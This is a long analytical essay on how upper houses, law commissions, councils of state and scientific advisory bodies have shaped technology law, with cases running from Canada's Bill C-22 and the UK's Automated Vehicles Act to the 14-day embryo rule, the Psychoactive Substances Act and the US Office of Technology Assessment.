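Despite the haste, MPs made more changes to the bill than senators did later. Reevely reports that the government accepted dozens of amendments in the Commons. These included a shorter limit on how long companies must keep metadata, set at six months in the Commons text according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). Pressure from companies, campaigners and opposition parties had therefore narrowed the bill before any senator examined it in detail.

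### What senators did with Bill C-22

The Senate had Bill C-22 for 168 days, compared with 98 in the Commons. Much of the Senate's time was summer recess, and second reading came only on 22 October, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), an article on anoni.net. The delay gave people time to reconsider the bill. A researcher at the Citizen Lab, a Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, argued that AI-driven cyber threats had changed significantly since June, making it riskier to leave weaknesses in communications systems.

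At the Senate national security committee's hearings in November, Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended a rule that the obligations on companies be necessary and proportionate. Senator John McNair asked four police representatives whether they would support such a rule, and each said no. Apple, Google and the Canadian Bar Association were among the last witnesses, and the committee began voting on amendments less than 24 hours after hearing them. In *No Compromise*, Geist (2026) infers that senators had probably drafted their amendments before that testimony. Geist, a law professor, had himself argued for changes at the committee, but the dates support his inference.

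Over two days the committee voted on 19 amendments and adopted 11. Six came from the bill's sponsor in the Senate, Baltej Dhillon, a retired officer of the federal police, who spoke for the government's position. Two more were technical changes that the government accepted. Of the other 11 amendments, only three passed. These were the main contested votes in the committee and the full Senate, as reported in Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) and Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026):

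| Proposal | Where | For–against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations on companies must be necessary and proportionate | Committee | 10–2 | Passed |
| Broader definition of "systemic vulnerability" | Committee | 8–5 | Passed |
| Annual report on orders for subscriber information | Committee | 7–6 | Passed |
| Reopen the debate on limiting metadata retention | Committee | 6–6 | Failed |
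| Ban on forcing companies to weaken encryption | Full Senate | 13–49 | Failed |
| The bill as a whole | Full Senate | 58–6 | Passed |

The Senate did useful technical work on the definition of "systemic vulnerability". The government had assured companies that they could refuse any requirement that would introduce such a vulnerability, so the strength of that assurance depends on the definition. Under the Commons text, a risk counted only if it was based on recognised international technical standards. A company that had found a new weakness might have had to wait for a standard to cover it before it could refuse. Senators removed that condition and added the risk of someone altering data to the definition. They kept an exclusion for risks that affect only people under a warrant.

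Scrutiny of the bill's metadata rules went less well. Senator Colin Deacon proposed requiring companies to keep only the kinds of data they already collected. Officials replied that this would undermine one of the bill's main goals, and cited the signals between phones and cell towers as an example of data they wanted kept. The committee rejected the amendment on a Tuesday evening. The next day Deacon asked to reopen the question because colleagues had said they "did not fully understand" the arguments in the rush of the night before. Two senators who had voted against the amendment, including the committee's chair, voted to discuss it again, but the motion failed on a tie.

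Senators had held the bill for five months by then, and some of them still voted on its most disputed provision without following the argument. A long timetable does not guarantee careful review if all the decisions come in the last two days. A simple remedy would be to leave a week or two between the last witness and the first vote.

In *Let the Senate Leader's cajoling begin*, parliamentary journalist Dale Smith (2026) expected, based on past behaviour, that the full Senate would remove the committee's changes once the government's leader there started asking for favours. Instead, the Senate sent the bill back to the Commons with amendments that the government opposed.

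But senators would not go further than the committee had. On 3 December Yuen Pau Woo, an independent whom Trudeau had appointed, proposed that Part 2 should never compel a company to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. Senator Tony Dean said the amendment would erode the framework that police had wanted for two decades, and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When Senator Paula Simons asked how it could be both, Dean replied that he "obviously" believed it could.

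Dean could have given a better answer by pointing out that Woo's wording covered every kind of electronic protection, so it might have blocked some legitimate requests even if end-to-end encryption was never at risk. In a careful debate, senators would have asked whether a narrower clause could protect encryption without blocking those requests. The Senate rejected the amendment by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions.

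Another supporter of the bill, Pierre Dalphond, pointed out that its decryption clause followed an American law, and asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google and Signal than the United States did. Geist replies that the American law applies to telecommunications carriers and expressly excludes messaging services. If Geist is right, the comparison was wrong about the companies Dalphond named, and expert staff could have checked this in an afternoon.

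The technology companies lobbied openly for limits on metadata and protection for encryption and lost on both, so on this bill at least, they did not capture the independent senators. The police did not get everything they wanted either, since the committee adopted the proportionality rule by 10 votes to 2 after all four police witnesses had rejected it. Senators were willing to add legal safeguards, a better definition and a duty to report, but they sided with the elected government on the two largest policy questions. Most then voted for the bill, as in 2015–19.

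MPs will decide how much of this becomes law. On 4 December the bill was on its way back to the Commons, which had not yet responded. The government supported eight of the Senate committee's amendments but opposed the proportionality rule, which Geist considers the most important. If MPs reject that rule and senators give way as usual, the Senate's main achievement will be making ministers explain their refusal in public.

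### The Senate and AI

Independent senators have not had the chance to do the same with a general AI law, because the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died before it reached the Senate.

Between February and May 2026 the Canadian Senate's human rights committee studied how AI affects human rights and economic security. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, found the overall effect on jobs inconclusive but warned that AI might reduce entry-level work for young people and deepen existing inequalities. The committee was also concerned about surveillance at work, discrimination by algorithms and the lack of meaningful ways to hold anyone accountable. These findings could help a drafter decide which harms an AI bill should cover, but deciding which models it should apply to, or what counts as an adequate safety test, would take a different kind of inquiry.

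Senators tend to regard such inquiries as their best work. De Paiva and Malloy interviewed six of them in 2023, from all the organised groups, and found Conservatives and independents equally proud of their committees. There is less evidence from outside the Senate. In an earlier study, Lawlor and Crandall complained that scholars praised Senate committees without much systematic research, and found that committees varied a great deal in how actively they amended bills. Senators also largely choose their own committees, and most sit on two or three at once. A senator who wants to specialise in AI can do so, but the appointment process does not ensure that any will, because the board selects for independence and personal distinction, not knowledge of the laws the Senate will review.

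## Do law commissions and councils of state produce better technology law?

Law commissioners, unlike Canadian senators, are chosen for their knowledge of law. The Law Commission of England and Wales has a judge as chair and four other commissioners, all currently law professors. With about 80 staff, they spend years on a subject before Parliament sees a bill. The Commission is Britain's closest equivalent to the small drafting body that Mill wanted, except that Parliament can rewrite its bills and ministers can ignore them.

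A council of state also involves legal experts before parliament considers a bill, but only after the government has drafted it.

### From a suggestion to a bill

Every few years the Commission draws up a programme of projects, which the Lord Chancellor must approve. Ministers can also refer other subjects to the Commission at any time. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records that the consultation on its latest programme drew about 500 responses suggesting nearly 200 topics, of which the Commission chose ten.

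The Law Commission's *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023) lists what the Commission considers when choosing projects: the likely benefits, the support for reform, the urgency, the balance of its work, and whether an independent, non-political body is the right one to do it. The Commission refuses party-political subjects, so its review of electoral law left out voting systems, constituency boundaries and the question of who may vote. Since 2010 the responsible minister has also had to confirm a "serious intention" to reform an area before a project on it can join the programme. The minister doesn't have to accept the results, but the requirement makes it harder to send an awkward problem to the Commission just to postpone it.

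After agreeing the scope with the relevant department, the Commission's lawyers study the existing law and publish a consultation paper with provisional proposals. People can object to a specific plan, and the commissioners can change it before they settle their policy. Professional drafters usually turn the policy into a bill, which the Commission publishes along with its final report, an analysis of the responses, and an estimate of costs and benefits. Readers can check how the commissioners dealt with an objection, which is often impossible when ministers and peers settle an amendment in private.

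The department should give an interim response within six months and a final one within a year, though departments sometimes miss these deadlines. If ministers accept the report, its bill can compete for a place in the government's legislative programme or go through a special House of Lords procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills. Under that procedure, peers debate the bill's principle in a committee instead of the main chamber. A second committee then questions witnesses and examines each clause, before the usual report stage and third reading. Twelve bills have gone through this procedure since 2009.

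No rule defines "uncontroversial", so the party leaderships in the Lords decide in private discussions. This can give an interest group considerable influence. The government left a clause on late payment of insurance claims out of a 2014 bill because some in the insurance industry did not support it. Parliament enacted the clause two years later in a different Act.

### How many reports become law?

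The Commission published 262 law reform reports between 1965 and March 2026, and it counts 171 of them (65%) as implemented in whole or in part. That count is generous because it includes reports that governments have accepted but are still implementing. Governments rejected 31 reports outright.

The average also hides a long decline. The Law Commission quotes calculations by the legal scholar Wilson Stark, who found an implementation rate of 96% for the first decade, 83% for 1985–94 and 50% for 2005–14. Newer reports have had less time to be implemented, and some are implemented very late. Parliament took 23 years to act on a recommendation to abolish the crime of blasphemy, a delay that would probably make a technology report useless.

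Governments that shelve a report usually say that circumstances have changed, that it is too technical or politically sensitive, or that Parliament has no time. Lack of time is a weak explanation, because Makower and Laurence Smyth, whose research the Commission cites, found that the Commission's bills took up about 0.05% of a session's time on the floor of the House of Commons. They concluded that the bills have difficulty because ministers have other priorities, and that recommendations are more likely to succeed when they fit into a flagship bill.

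Ministers can also shelve a report without formally rejecting it. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) lists no decisions against implementation, but it states that the government will not bring forward the Commission's surrogacy bill for now because legislative time is limited. It also records that a previous government dropped a plan to change when online shoppers come to own their purchases, after learning that retailers would have to change their order systems radically. The Commission still lists its report on that change as pending.

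### Automated vehicles

In March 2018 the government asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles. They first consulted on safety and legal liability, in November 2018. The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles* dates the second consultation, on passenger services, to October 2019. A third, in December 2020, set out a complete scheme. The Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* reports 404 written responses and more than 350 meetings. The two commissions published their joint report on 26 January 2022.

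The main legal difficulty was that British traffic law places most of its duties on "the driver". If a car drives itself through a red light, the person in the driving seat may have done nothing wrong, but the law has nobody else to hold responsible.

The commissions proposed new legal roles for automated driving. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation is responsible to a regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator also has duties. Companies commit an offence if they hide or misstate safety information, and nobody may market a driver-assistance feature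 as self-driving.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted this structure. A 2018 Act already made insurers compensate the victims of a self-driving car without proof of fault, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. The commissions' main contribution was to move criminal and regulatory responsibility from the person in the seat to companies.

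They left the hardest question, how safe the vehicles must be, to ministers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards they had considered:

1. As safe as someone who drives competently and carefully.
2. As safe as someone who never causes an accident through their own fault.
3. Safer overall than the average human driver.

The third option is by far the easiest to meet, because the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

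Parliament's most important change to the bill was to its safety standard. The bill that ministers introduced in the Lords in November 2023 required only that roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. Peers thought this too weak, and in February 2024 the government added a requirement that the vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The commissions had already consulted on this standard, and ministers had proposed it as policy in 2022, but putting it in the Act stopped a later minister from choosing a lower one without Parliament's agreement.

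The whole process will have taken more than nine years if the government keeps to its current plan:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commissions' review | March 2018 to January 2022 | 3 years 10 months |
| Government response and preparation of the bill | January 2022 to November 2023 | 1 year 10 months |
| Passage through Parliament | November 2023 to May 2024 | 6 months |
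| Detailed rules and other implementation | May 2024 to the second half of 2027 (planned) | More than 3 years |

The review was the longest single stage, but it took less than half the total time. Much of the rest arose because the Act leaves detailed rules for ministers to make later. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles from June to 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport proposes a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act allows. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that a higher one might conflict with international rules and delay safer vehicles. Members of the public in its research workshops found even "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

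The new system has changed little for passengers so far. As of June 2026, ministers had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). A permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May, but London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September, did not use it. Its cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the law still requires a human driver (Popa, 2026).

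Some of the remaining disputes are about the effects of self-driving vehicles rather than legal design. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers congestion, access for disabled people and the jobs of taxi drivers. The commissions' scheme identifies who is responsible when a robotaxi breaks the law, but it doesn't settle whether having thousands of robotaxis would be good for London.

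### A very short Act on digital assets

The Commission's work on digital assets led to a much simpler law. English law traditionally recognised only physical things and legal rights, such as debts, as personal property. A bitcoin is neither, because it has no physical form and nobody owes its holder anything. The classification matters when a thief takes a bitcoin or an exchange goes bankrupt, because an owner usually has a stronger claim than someone who is only owed money.

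The previous government commissioned the project in 2020, and the Commission reported in June 2023. It concluded that some digital assets could be a third kind of property, and recommended a law to confirm this. After consulting on a draft, it published a final version in July 2024. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has one operative section, which provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. The Act does not define the third category or list what belongs in it, so judges can decide as new cases arise.

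This open wording is probably good drafting for a changing technology, because a list of crypto-tokens written in 2023 might already look dated. It works because courts are used to deciding what counts as property. A safety duty on AI developers could not be so open, because companies would need to know beforehand whether it applied to them.

The bill used the special procedure, yet it spent longer in Parliament than the far larger Automated Vehicles Bill. Ministers introduced it on 11 September 2024, and it completed its passage more than 14 months later, on 19 November 2025. Agreement on a bill's content does not make the government move it through Parliament quickly. The Ministry of Justice notes that the Treasury is still considering the Commission's recommendations on using digital assets as security for loans.

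Some of the Commission's useful technology work has not required an Act. In 2019 it set out the existing law on electronic signatures so that people could use them with confidence. Two years later it advised that existing law could deal with smart contracts, in which software carries out some of the terms. The Commission can tell ministers that a new law is unnecessary, whereas a revising chamber usually begins work after ministers have decided to legislate.

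### Artificial intelligence

In July 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025). It described problems without proposing reforms, which MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) notes is unusual for the Commission. The paper's three themes were how independently AI systems act, how people rely on them, and how developers train them.

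PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Law Commission's warning of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes. Someone who claims negligence must usually show that a particular person failed to take reasonable care. If a system changes after its release in a way nobody could have foreseen, the claim may fail against the developer, the business that deployed it and the user.

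Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission also raised the "perhaps radical" option of making some AI systems legal persons. Companies are already legal persons, so this would not mean treating software as human. The Commission was not convinced that any current system was advanced enough, but expected the idea to receive more attention. Legal personality alone would not help an injured person much, because a system without money or insurance could not pay damages.

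A more practical answer, drawn from automated vehicles, is to name a responsible company in advance. This is easier for cars than for general-purpose AI, because a car needs authorisation before it can drive itself and the company that applies is easy to identify. With a language model, one company may train it, a second adapt it and a third build it into a product, so a drafter would have to choose between them or divide the responsibility.

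The Commission has since approached AI through narrower projects, none of which aims at a general AI law. In September 2025 it began a review of product liability, the law on compensation for harm from defective goods, and aimed to publish proposals in autumn 2026. The current rules date from 1987. The law firm Freshfields expects the review to focus partly on emerging technologies. The Commission's programme also includes automated decision-making by public bodies. In May 2026 it published a final report on autonomy in aviation, covering drones, small electric passenger aircraft and air traffic management.

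### Councils of state in France and the Netherlands

The French constitution requires the government to ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion on each government bill before ministers approve it. The Conseil is also France's highest administrative court, and most of its members are career public lawyers. It checks whether a bill is clear, fits with existing law, and complies with the constitution and European law. The government can ignore the Conseil's advice, but must let it consider every question the bill raises. In 2003 the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, struck out an election rule because ministers had changed it after the Conseil's review.

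Bills from members of the French parliament can also go to the Conseil d'État. In 2019 it gave an opinion on a government-backed member's bill requiring large platforms to remove plainly illegal hate speech within 24 hours of a complaint. The Conseil suggested changes, several of which the bill's supporters adopted, but did not reject the deadline. Despite this review, the Constitutional Council struck the duty down in June 2020, largely because platforms would also have removed lawful posts to avoid fines.

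The Dutch Council of State advises on bills before they reach parliament and on many of the detailed rules that ministers make under existing Acts. The government must answer each opinion in writing and publish both documents, so members of parliament can see which warnings it rejected and why.

In 2014 the Council reviewed draft rules for SyRI, a system that combined government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It warned that the list of permitted data was so broad that hardly any personal information fell outside it. The government went ahead anyway, keeping a list of 17 broad categories. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because people could not find out how the system assessed them. The Council had identified a central problem nearly six years earlier but had no power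 to delay the rules.

A council of state is faster than a law commission and sees a wider range of legislation, because every government bill must pass through it, but it has less chance to reshape a policy, since ministers have already chosen one. The Dutch Council could warn that a list of data was too long, whereas the British commissions could start by asking who should be responsible for a driverless car.

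### Independence from ministers

Advisory bodies are insulated from voters, but governments can still close them. Canada set up a Law Reform Commission in 1971 and abolished it in the early 1990s. A successor opened in 1997 and lost its funding in 2006, although the Act that created it remained in force. The government revived it in 2023. Northern Ireland's commission also still exists in law, but has not operated since 2015.

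The Law Commission of England and Wales depends on ministers for money as well as appointments. In 2020 its chair told MPs that a new funding model would end its reliance on income from other departments. But in 2025–26 its running costs were £6.69 million against core funding of £5.16 million, and departments that had requested projects helped cover the difference. A department that pays for a review cannot dictate the result, but it can influence which subjects the Commission has time to examine.

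### Are these bodies expert, or are their questions easier?

The 65% implementation rate is weak evidence of the Commission's expertise, because the Commission avoids party-political projects and seeks a minister's support before adding a project to its programme. A body could reach 100% without contributing anything by recommending only what ministers already wanted. The rate also does not measure whether the resulting laws work.

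Forecasts of economic benefits have a similar weakness. Economists estimated that the Commission's five most valuable projects completed since 2019 would bring gains of about £670 million over ten years. That is a lot for a body with a budget of under £7 million a year, but the figure is a prediction, it covers only the best projects, and the Commission paid for the estimate.

The Commission does take on some contentious subjects, but good legal work on these has not created the political will to legislate. Ministers put aside its full bill on surrogacy and have not acted on its 2007 scheme for unmarried couples who separate. Its 2021 report on hate crime is still awaiting a decision.

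Easier questions are only part of the explanation. Moving criminal responsibility from a person to a company was a difficult and significant change, and the commissions developed a workable scheme for it over three consultations. They also recognised that lawyers could work out who should be responsible, but that ministers and Parliament should decide how much danger the public should accept. Separating the two questions takes skill, and Canadian senators did it less well when they had two days to vote on amendments to Bill C-22. Still, the commissions had almost four years and a full-time staff, and nobody has tested whether a government department with the same time and people would have done just as well.

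## Do lawmakers act on the advice of standing scientific committees?

The law commissions worked out who should be responsible for a driverless car's mistakes, but governments turn to scientific committees for estimates that lawyers cannot make, such as how often the car will hit someone. Gossop and Hall point out in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* that British ministers have no obligation to accept their experts' recommendations.

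Lawmakers have sometimes written a committee's advice into law almost unchanged. But a minister has also dismissed an adviser who publicly disagreed with policy, and the US Congress stopped funding an agency that both parties had jointly overseen for 22 years.

### How a committee arrived at 14 days

In July 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and research on human embryos. The committee had 16 members from medicine, law, theology and other fields, and two years to finish. Warnock knew nothing about embryology at the start, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist who could explain what happens in an embryo's first weeks, had the most influence on the outcome.

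Some people believed that an embryo has the moral status of a person from fertilisation, so any experiment on one would be wrong. Others thought that a cluster of cells without nerves had no such status. Scientific evidence could not settle this. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule* describes how the Warnock committee's members, divided at first, soon agreed that if doctors were going to offer IVF, they needed embryo research to improve its success rates. Most of the committee then moved from debating whether to allow research to debating where to stop it, though three members still dissented from allowing any.

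An embryo's primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the body's future axis, appears at roughly fourteen days. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee could regard it as a definite individual. Fourteen days is also well before an embryo could feel pain. The limit was a compromise that let some research go ahead. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, notes that the committee did not think an embryo acquired moral status on the fourteenth day.

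Warnock wanted the limit set in days rather than by stage of development, so that the law would be certain. Embryologists might disagree about whether the primitive streak had appeared, but anyone can count the days from the fertilisation date in a laboratory's records. People who disagreed about what an embryo is could therefore still agree on whether a laboratory had broken the rule. The committee's 1984 report proposed making research on an embryo beyond that limit a crime.

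The UK Parliament took six years to adopt the Warnock committee's recommendation to allow research on embryos for up to 14 days. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned to change MPs' minds. When the government legislated, it offered Parliament two versions of the main clause, one banning research and one allowing it for up to 14 days, and gave members a free vote. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research.

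The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 also set up a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and laboratories. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* calls it the first body of its kind in the world. Warnock's committee was temporary, so the British system had no standing body until the Act.

A good rule proposed by an advisory body does not always become law. An American advisory board had proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, but the limit never became US law, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. The US government let the board lapse in 1980.

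The British limit was also easy for scientists to accept, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. In 2016 two teams came close. The HFEA has since proposed extending the limit to 28 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) forms part of a separate review. The rule may be harder to defend, or to change, now that it prevents feasible experiments.

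### Mitochondrial donation

The HFEA was still operating when a new technique raised a question that Parliament had not anticipated in the 1990 Act. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can avoid these diseases by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, but the child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children.

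The law banned the use of such eggs in treatment, but in 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to lift the ban for this one purpose if both houses approved the regulations. At the government's request, the HFEA convened a panel of scientists, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel listed experiments it wanted done and later examined the results. By 2014 it had found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, though it still wanted more research. The Nuffield Council considered the ethics separately in 2012, and the HFEA ran a public consultation.

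In February 2015 MPs approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128, and peers rejected an attempt to delay them by 280 to 48. Members on both sides could draw on four years of published findings. Nobody had asked the scientists to decide the moral question, and opponents could still argue that altering inherited DNA was wrong or that the evidence was incomplete. Parliament also did not have to approve treatment for every affected family at once, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides each case.

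### The drugs council and its chair

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) has a stronger legal position than most British scientific committees. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers must consult it before they change a drug's class, which determines the maximum penalties, but they can ignore its recommendations.

In October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. In a lecture, Nutt had called the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis relatively small, and claimed that supporters of moving ecstasy to a lower drug class had won the intellectual argument. Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* quotes Johnson's letter, in which he wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". Johnson had a point, since an adviser who campaigns against a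 minister's policy is in an awkward position. But Parliament needs to know when ministers have rejected advice and why, so an adviser who must keep quiet after losing an argument is of little use to it.

Several members resigned in protest. The Commons science committee asked Johnson, Nutt and two chief scientific advisers for their accounts, and planned to use them in its work on new principles for treating independent advice (UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009)). The Home Office later agreed with the council on a protocol that recognised its independence.

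Ten years later another member resigned, complaining that ministers were not keeping to the protocol. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Ten years of ‘independence’ in drug policy advice*, this former member accepts that ministers have a democratic right to ignore advice, but objects to how they chose the advisers. The Home Office had blocked qualified candidates after vetting their Twitter posts, including posts on Brexit and on the Windrush scandal over the treatment of Caribbean migrants. If ministers pick scientists who already agree with them, they may never need to reject the committee's advice, and outsiders could mistake this for respect for evidence.

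### Warnings about the Psychoactive Substances Act

In 2015 the council was in a position closer to that of a reviewer of AI bills, because it was commenting on a bill about a fast-changing technology. Chemists were altering banned drugs slightly to make "legal highs" that no existing ban covered. The Conservatives had promised in their manifesto to ban all new psychoactive substances. The bill banned the supply of anything that affects a person's mental state by acting on the central nervous system, apart from listed exceptions such as alcohol.

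Ministers could cite a separate expert panel that had recommended a general ban the year before. But the BBC's *Drugs ban 'safety-valve' removed* reported that the panel had been evenly divided over substances that do little harm, and that Home Office officials had drafted its final report. The bill left out a clause that some panel members had insisted on to exclude such substances from the ban.

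The Home Secretary, Theresa May, wrote to the council on 26 May 2015, two days before the bill entered the Lords. The council replied on 2 July with eight concerns, set out in the ACMD's *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015). Among them were that:

- without the word "novel", the ban covered far more than legal highs, and nobody could list every harmless substance that needed an exception;
- prosecutors might be unable to prove in court that a substance was psychoactive;
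- the bill did not require a substance to be harmful;
- it could obstruct laboratory research and the sale of herbal medicines;
- a young person who bought drugs online for a group of friends could face prosecution as a supplier;
- closing shops would push sales to street dealers and the internet.

By then the bill was less than three weeks from its last stage in the Lords. The ACMD said in a second letter that it had "only a narrow window of opportunity" to recommend amendments. Its members met officials over the summer and eventually proposed a narrower definition, which would have added laboratory tests comparing a substance with drugs already illegal (ACMD (2015)).

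May sent a full reply on 27 October, in time for MPs' detailed scrutiny that week. The Home Office's *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015) records that she accepted exemptions for research, herbal products and healthcare, a duty to consult the council before making certain regulations, and a published review of the Act after 30 months. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Psychoactive Substances Bill Home Office response* shows that other scientists had also pressed for the research exemption.

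May rejected a narrower definition and a test of harm. She argued that experts would disagree about whether a new substance was similar enough to an illegal one, and that prosecutors would have to prove harm when hardly anyone had studied the substance. These were serious reasons from people who knew about prosecutions, and a workable law needed that knowledge as well as the council's expertise in pharmacology.

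Later evidence does not entirely support the council. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), the courts had sided with the government each time defendants disputed that a substance fell under the Act. At least 332 shops had stopped selling legal highs, and use had fallen considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. The department found no evidence of harm to the exempted trades, though ministers had widened the exemptions after the council's warning.

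The council was right about dealers, who replaced shops as the main source. Use in prisons continued or grew, and chemists kept developing new substances. The Home Office was evaluating its own work, although a group of council members commented on the drafts. Nobody can say whether the council's narrower version would have done better. Ministers did not follow its main recommendation, but they improved the bill by accepting several smaller ones. Much the same happened to the Canadian Senate's amendments on streaming and news.

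The government has been more willing to accept advice on specific substances. In March 2016 it asked the council whether alkyl nitrites, known as poppers, counted as psychoactive under the new Act. The council advised that they did not act directly on the brain, so the Act did not cover them, and ministers agreed within days. In *Psychoactive Substances Act and the alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)*, Bradley (2016) thanked the council for its prompt answer. The Home Office's *Government response to 3 medicines reports* records that in February 2026 ministers accepted the council's advice on how to control five medicines.

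Ministers can reject the council's advice even when they have asked a specific question. In March 2023 the council found that the 2016 Act was still the right law for nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Ministers announced the same month that they would make it a Class C drug, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government plans to make nitrous oxide a controlled substance*. The Home Office's *Media fact sheet nitrous oxide ban* (2023) defended the decision by saying the government could take "a broader view", and cited public concern about drug use on the streets. Ministers then had a legal duty to consult the council again, but they had already decided on the ban, and the remaining questions were about lawful uses of the gas.

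### Why Congress closed its own technology office

The US Congress once had its own scientific advisers. During the 1960s, members complained that they had to judge technical programmes on the word of the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often took expert evidence from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. A committee chair usually requested a study and the board approved it. The staff, who numbered about 200 by the time the office closed, then gathered evidence and sent drafts to outside experts for review. Reports set out several policy options but did not recommend one, according to *Congress's own think tank* (2014). This made it hard for either party to dismiss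 the office as an opponent.

The Office of Technology Assessment made no recommendations, so its influence on Congress is hard to measure. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment be privatized* judged that the office's reports had a clear effect on Congress only occasionally. The office's 1983 study of lie detectors is a likely example. It found little evidence that they worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

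In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists the complaints: reports took too long for the pace of legislation, some seemed biased, and other agencies could do the work. The last complaint, duplication, was central to the debate. Republicans had also promised to shrink the federal government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a party committee that thought the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could take over many of the office's duties.

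The office cost $22 million a year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Closing it saved little, but it had few defenders outside Congress, and because it did not take sides, no party or industry depended on it. Its bipartisan board kept its reports balanced but could not protect its budget once one party controlled both houses and wanted cuts.

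Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so to revive the office it would only need to fund it and appoint new people. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted to give it $6 million, about a sixth of its old budget after inflation, but the final spending law included no money for it. Congress had also asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to assess technologies. The agency produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

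A study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration favoured strengthening existing agencies and proposed a congressional science adviser, whose staff would help committees use technical advice (Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*). The proposal addressed a problem the old office had not fully solved, which is that a committee with two days to amend a bill can make little use of a 200-page assessment if it has no one who can read it quickly.

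### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They include specialists in advanced models, engineering and technical auditing, so the panel knows far more about AI than any upper house.

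Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI applied through an open call and serve in a personal capacity for two years, which the Commission can renew. The panel must include at least one and at most three members from each EU member state and associated country (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), which commits about half the seats to geographical balance. During their terms, members must declare their interests publicly and may not work for a provider of general-purpose models or have a contract with one (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). The ban reduces conflicts of interest but excludes the people with the most current knowledge of unreleased models.

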